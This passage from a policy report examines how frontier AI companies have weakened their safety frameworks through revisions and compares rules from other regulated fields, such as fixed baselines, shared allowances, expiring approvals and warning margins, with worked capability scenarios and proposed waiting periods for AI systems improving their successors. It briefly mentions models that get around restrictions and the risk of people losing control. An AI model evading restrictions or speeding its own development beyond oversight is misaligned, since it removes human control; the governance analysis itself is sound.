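- It depends on how finely one divides a document. Counted by section instead of by commitment, the share falls to 49%.
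- It gives a trivial edit the same weight as the loss of a central promise.
- Versions of Claude did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it. The models often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part.

The finding about the direction of the changes is more robust. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their shares of weakenings were 78% and 77%, compared with Zhu's 85% for the same sample. But all the coders followed Zhu's rules, so people who define weakening differently might get a different result.

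### Learning or moving the line

Some of these revisions probably improved the frameworks. The first versions were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and companies have since learned which parts work. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had played no practical role. It also separated a model's ability to speed up AI research from its ability to act alone for long periods, because the two require different tests.

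The less charitable reading is that a company rewrites a promise when keeping it is about to become a burden. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They warn that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

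One test is whether the company announced the change and gave its reasons. The largest revision in Zhu's study, Anthropic's move to version 3.0 in 2026, only partly passes. Anthropic publicly explained at length why it was making the main change, which was to give up promises to act alone. But its explanation left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the end of a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

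Timing provides a second test, because a company has less to gain from revising a threshold while its models are still far below it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision does well on this test, since the company then believed that none of its models could pose severe risks in areas such as biology or hacking, even without safeguards. Anthropic's change to ASL-3 security does badly because it came eight days before the standard first applied. OpenAI's current rewrite also does badly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported it in August, when Astra was already at or near the Critical level. Bad timing is a reason to look harder at any change that loosens a rule, but it is much less of a concern when the change tightens one. It doesn't prove bad faith, since a company learns most about dangerous hacking from the first model that can do it.

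The third test is whether revisions go both ways. New evidence should sometimes show that a safeguard was too weak and sometimes that it was unnecessary. Zhu's counts for three companies differ considerably:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 35 of 79 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 of 42 |
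| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 32 |
| Anthropic, 2026 (version 3.0) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 of 86 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 (version 3.1) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |

Google DeepMind's two revisions came closest to a balance, weakening 23 commitments and strengthening 17. Anthropic's two revisions weakened 103 and strengthened 14. New safeguards also matter, because they can make up for old ones that were weakened. A lopsided count could also have an innocent explanation, because if the first frameworks promised more than anyone could deliver, honest corrections would mostly weaken them.

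That explanation works less well for the thresholds themselves. Experience with real models ought to make a threshold more exact, as companies learn which abilities matter and how to measure them. A company that had learned from its evidence could at least replace an old number with the one it now thinks is right. But Zhu found that when companies changed their thresholds and triggers, they repeatedly removed numbers, as Google DeepMind did with its doubling from 2020–2024 rates. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

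## Rules designed to resist drift

A company that deletes a number from its threshold makes the threshold easier to reinterpret later. In fields other than AI, lawmakers have sometimes made such drift harder by writing rules that fix the baseline, add up small changes, or require a reassessment after a set time. Most of these rules have been in use long enough for their drawbacks and failures to be known.

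### A date that does not move

The 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco treats a product as new unless it was on general sale in the United States on February 15, 2007, and its maker has not changed it since. Sponsors had introduced an earlier version of the bill that day, so companies could not get an exemption by rushing products out while Congress debated. The EU's AI Act has a weaker safeguard, since a company can still get an exemption for a high-risk system by selling one unit before December 2027.

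The maker of a new tobacco product can go through a full review, in which it must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of public health". It can instead show that the product is substantially equivalent to a reference product, under a test much like the one for medical devices.

The statute allows chains of comparisons despite its fixed date, because it also accepts as a reference any product that the FDA has already found equivalent. But another clause requires equivalence to a product from February 2007, and the FDA's 2021 rule on these applications lets the agency look back along the chain to that product. A chain can therefore save paperwork without moving the baseline, as long as officials look back. The 510(k) route for medical devices does not require equivalence to a product from a fixed date.

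The tobacco date lets cigarettes from 2007 stay on sale unchanged without any review, although they are among the deadliest consumer products ever sold. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on the American market that early, so nearly all needed the full review when the FDA extended the rules to them in 2016. Companies applied for more than six million products. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39, all from four companies, and many of the e-cigarettes in shops had no authorisation. A fixed date stops products from getting worse than the baseline, but it doesn't improve a bad baseline and can hold back a less harmful substitute.

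### An allowance that everyone shares

Even when a rule uses a fixed baseline, small increases from many companies can add up. The Clean Air Act's Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme addresses this in areas where the air already meets national standards. In most of these areas, combined emissions from all sources may raise the yearly average for sulfur dioxide by no more than 20 micrograms per cubic metre above the baseline. The limit is 91 over 24 hours and 512 over three hours. In large national parks and wilderness areas, the yearly limit is only 2.

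Suppose three new factories add 8, 7 and 4 micrograms to the yearly average. A fourth would add only 3, less than any of the others, but would bring the total to 22, which is over the limit. The state must refuse the permit unless the company keeps the total within the limit, for example by paying an older plant to cut its emissions.

The first company to apply for a permit for a major new source sets the baseline for its area. Most earlier pollution is part of the baseline and doesn't count against the allowance, so it is grandfathered. Later growth does count, including growth in traffic and small workshops that nobody reviews individually, so the state has to keep an accurate running total. The baseline itself can be disputed. In the early 2000s, North Dakota and the EPA disagreed about whether power plants had used up the allowance at Theodore Roosevelt National Park, largely because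 they calculated the baseline emissions differently.

Applying this to AI would require a unit of risk that officials can add up across companies, as they can with micrograms of sulfur dioxide. Nobody can yet measure how much catastrophic risk one model contributes in such a unit. An allowance also favors companies that enter early. If three large developers had used 19 of the 20 units, the remaining unit might be too little for a newcomer, even one with a safer model.

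### Approvals that run out

The EU approves the active ingredient of a pesticide for at most ten years the first time, and usually for at most fifteen on renewal. The limit is seven years for substances it would like farmers to replace. The maker has to apply for renewal about three years before the approval ends and show that the substance meets current standards, not those in force when it was first approved.

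The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows that expiring approvals can work, though slowly. Its EU approval began in 2006 and should have ended in 2016, but the Commission extended it several times while officials reviewed the substance. In 2019 the EU's food safety agency concluded that chlorpyrifos might damage DNA and harm children's developing brains, and that it could not set a safe level of exposure. The EU refused to renew the approval in January 2020. It did not have to prove that the product had changed, which the American government had to do with old power plants.

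The extensions are the weak point because the law allows them when the maker is not to blame for a delay. An understaffed regulator can therefore turn a ten-year approval into a much longer one. In December 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the end date for most substances and reviewing them when there is a reason to, which would put much of the burden of starting a review back on officials.

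An expiry date also achieves little if the requirements for renewal are easy to meet. *Trading Grandfathered Air*, by Potts, explains that large American power plants need operating permits that must be renewed every five years, when officials can tighten the standards. But states mostly decide the limits for unmodified old plants, so a plant from 1965 can renew its permit many times without meeting the standard for new ones. Potts would exempt existing plants from New Source Review and instead make them install the most effective controls on a timetable. Owners could then no longer escape the upgrade by avoiding a "major modification".

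### Starting again from zero

Some regulators leave an approval in force but examine the whole system at set intervals. French nuclear reactors have no fixed closing date. Every ten years their operator, EDF, must review each reactor in full and compare it with current safety standards as well as its original design. In 2021 the nuclear regulator allowed the 32 oldest reactors to run beyond 40 years, provided the company made improvements to bring their safety closer to that of EDF's newest design.

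Periodic review suits equipment that changes slowly and that a country can't easily do without. Unlike an expiring approval, it requires the regulator to act if the review goes badly, and a regulator may hesitate to close a plant that supplies a whole region. A developer that released four AI models a year would also release 40 between reviews ten years apart. If every third model were reviewed instead, the developer might influence the timing by deciding which updates to call a model.

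### A warning line before the limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea advises European governments on fish stocks. Its scientists estimate a limit, the weight of spawning fish below which a stock struggles to reproduce. Because they can't count fish exactly, they also set a warning level, often about 40% higher. With the usual error in the estimates, a stock estimated to be at the warning level has only about a 5% chance of being below the limit.

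The margin is useful only if someone acts on the warning, and European ministers for years set many quotas above the scientific advice.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply the idea to models whose weights anyone can download. The framework, by the organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, has "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. They therefore recommend that testers measure what a skilled attacker could get from the model after retraining it, rather than how it behaves at release. They give no figure for how much lower the line should be.

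The margin between the warning line and the danger line also has to be wider than the largest likely improvement from one model to the next. If the warning line is at 174 and the danger line is at 200, a developer that starts at 100 and improves each model by 10% will release two models between the lines, at 177 and 195. If each model improves by 30%, the scores run 100, 130, 169 and 220, so the first model to set off the warning is already past the danger line.

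### Changes agreed in advance

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The law was meant partly for software that its maker keeps retraining. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but any significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

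Suppose a program finds 92% of collapsed lungs on X-rays. The plan might let the company retrain it every three months on images from more hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 90% and that false alarms stay below 8%. Even after 50 updates, the program would have to meet the same two limits. If the plan instead let each version find one percentage point fewer than the last, the program could fall to 80% within three years.

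Congress also closed off one source of drift. Another company that wants to use such a device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with a version the maker later produced under its plan.

The plan protects patients only against problems that its tests measure. A retrained program could keep its overall score while getting worse at reading children's X-rays. If the company tests every version on the same images, it may also choose versions that just happen to do well on them. Such a plan is also hard to write for a general-purpose model, whose next version may be able to do things nobody has thought of testing.

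### The same eight models under each rule

The series from the start of the report makes these designs easier to compare. Model 0 scores 100, each successor scores 10% more, and serious danger begins at 200, which model 8 passes. Suppose the developer releases four models a year, and that after each fresh approval it can improve its models by another 50% under a pre-approved plan.

| Rule | First review after model 0 | Reviews up to model 8 | First review of a model above 200 |
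|---|---|---|---|
| Review anything more than 10% above model 0 | Model 2 (121) | 7 | Model 8 (214) |
| Cumulative allowance of 50% above model 0 | Model 5 (161) | 4 | Model 8 (214) |
| Approval expires after 18 months | Model 6 (177) | 1 | Model 12 (314) |
| Full review of every third model | Model 3 (133) | 2 | Model 9 (236) |
| Warning line with a 15% margin, at 174 | Model 6 (177) | 3 | Model 8 (214) |
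| Pre-approved changes of up to 50% | Model 5 (161) | 1 | Model 10 (259) |

The three rules that catch model 8 on release all use a fixed line. The tightest requires seven reviews, six of them for models below the danger line. The warning line catches model 8 with only three reviews, but only because whoever drew it knew roughly where the danger began.

Fully reviewing every third model misses model 8 and finds the danger at model 9, one release too late. An expiring approval does worse, because officials renew it at 177 and don't look again until the score is 314. If they had renewed it for six months instead of 18, they would have reviewed model 8 on time. The pre-approved plan fails because its baseline moves. After model 5, the new range runs from 161 to 242. The same thing happens with a drone when reviewers restart the count of changed code after each review. A plan with its upper end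 permanently set at 150 would avoid this, but every model from the fifth onwards would then need a review.

Combining two rules takes little extra work. If the regulator reviewed every third model and also anything above 174, it would examine models 3, 6, 7 and 8. The warning line would catch model 8, and the regular reviews would give testers a chance to find a danger that the index doesn't measure.

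### Re-testing after a material change

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test a model after any "material change" in its training data, later training, architecture, use of tools or form of release. This modification trigger is based on the kind of change, so it would cover a developer that gave an old model new tools without retraining it. Only the affected parts need re-testing, which takes less work than a full review.

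The baseline, however, is the developer's last assessment, and the developer decides what counts as "material". A company that adds a little new training data each month could reasonably call every addition immaterial. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and they ask developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. That check could catch the drift, but they don't specify how often to make it or which model to measure the trend from.

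Another part of the framework explicitly uses a rolling baseline. Open models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive testing, and open models well below that level get lighter testing. As with other relative definitions, a model could qualify for lighter testing just because its competitors had improved.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule to address a more specific danger, that AI models will speed up the creation of their successors until people lose control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlines a law with five elements, including a "speed limit". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article about the essay, describes the speed limit as a waiting period before a company may use a "significantly more capable" frontier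 model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

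Whether a developer could avoid the legal version by taking small steps depends on which earlier model a new one must be "significantly more capable" than. If the threshold is a 25% gain and the law compares each model with its predecessor, a developer whose models improve by 10% each time will never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a similar proposal on the forum LessWrong, compares each model with the last one that completed its wait. Every third model would then have to wait. The proposal also sets an absolute minimum level of capability, below which models don't have to wait.

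Anthropic's promise is broader in one way, because it applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", however slightly. But the frontier rises whenever anyone releases a better model. If "frontier" refers to the whole industry and a competitor is ahead, Anthropic could build a model much better than its last one and start using it immediately.

The LessWrong post also mentions a rule from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months ago may do or assist AI research. This version is the hardest to avoid through small steps, because every model must wait nine months, whether it is 1% or 100% better than the last. If a developer keeps updating a model, someone still has to establish when its training finished. To address this, annawang suggests that developers file a digital fingerprint of each version's weights with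 an auditor, which would start the nine-month wait for that version only.

Small steps can weaken the wait even when it applies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse. In the worked series, researchers waiting for model 8 would still have model 7, which scores 91% as high. These figures come from one forecasting model and could be well off, but the mechanism is plausible.

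The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's promise to slowing down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting on its successor. Both can be right, because limiting the pace of development gives people more time to notice a danger but does not set a level at which to stop. Another part of the proposed law would set such a level, by blocking the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. It would then matter a great deal who wrote those thresholds and who could change them.

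### Banning the precursors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would set its threshold well below the dangerous level of capability. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so a developer could not avoid the definition by stopping one small update short. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

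Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) quotes the list, which begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

Resemblance to an accepted model is no defence under this rule, since the bill's only test is whether a system has the trait. A system's age is no defence either, because the ban on possession covers existing systems. But "greatly accelerate" needs a baseline, and the quoted text doesn't give one. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. The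 acceleration looks large against that fixed period but would look slight against the month before.

Reason's main objection is that today's models already have the traits. The sponsors' own press release said current models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Supporters can reply that they want a pause. But a line that the leading companies have already crossed would put Congress under heavy pressure to exempt existing models or read "automate" narrowly. Either would bring back the problems that the strict wording avoids.

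The bill also defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, that phrase could cover even the spelling checker, because superintelligence could be traced back to it through a series of small steps. A finite list of traits would prevent this.

### Old baselines, expensive reviews and misplaced lines

As a fixed baseline ages, evidence about it gets harder to find. To use a cigarette from February 2007 as a baseline, a company may need sales records and a product that nobody has made for a decade. An AI developer, by contrast, can store an exact copy of model 0 and run new tests on it at any time. But a baseline for how fast people worked in a past year, like OpenAI's for 2024, still depends on records made at the time. Regulators can also report how a new model compares with the previous model as well as with the fixed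 baseline, which shows whether the difference from the baseline came from a recent jump or years of small gains.

Repeated review is expensive, and the cost can determine what passes. When the EU re-examined about 1,000 pesticide ingredients that were on sale before 1993, only about 250 passed. Only about 70 failed on safety. Most of the others were dropped because no company submitted complete evidence for them, so some harmless products for minor crops were probably lost too. Like the American review of old medicines, the EU review removed many products that had never been shown to merit approval, but it also favoured companies that could afford the studies.

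The same would happen with AI. A $2 million review would take a fifth of a small company's $10 million budget but a negligible share of a large developer's. Basing reviews on the number of releases also gives developers a reason to release fewer, larger updates, which deprives testers of the early warnings that small steps provide. Partly for this reason, annawang would let developers keep training while they wait, since making them stop would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

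An early line can be in the wrong place. If serious danger begins at 300, a warning at 174 triggers six reviews of harmless models (models 6 to 11) before it catches a dangerous one. If danger begins at 150, the warning comes one model too late. A late warning is worse if the developer has already published the model's weights, which is a good reason to release them last. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then gave customers access to a hosted version, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.
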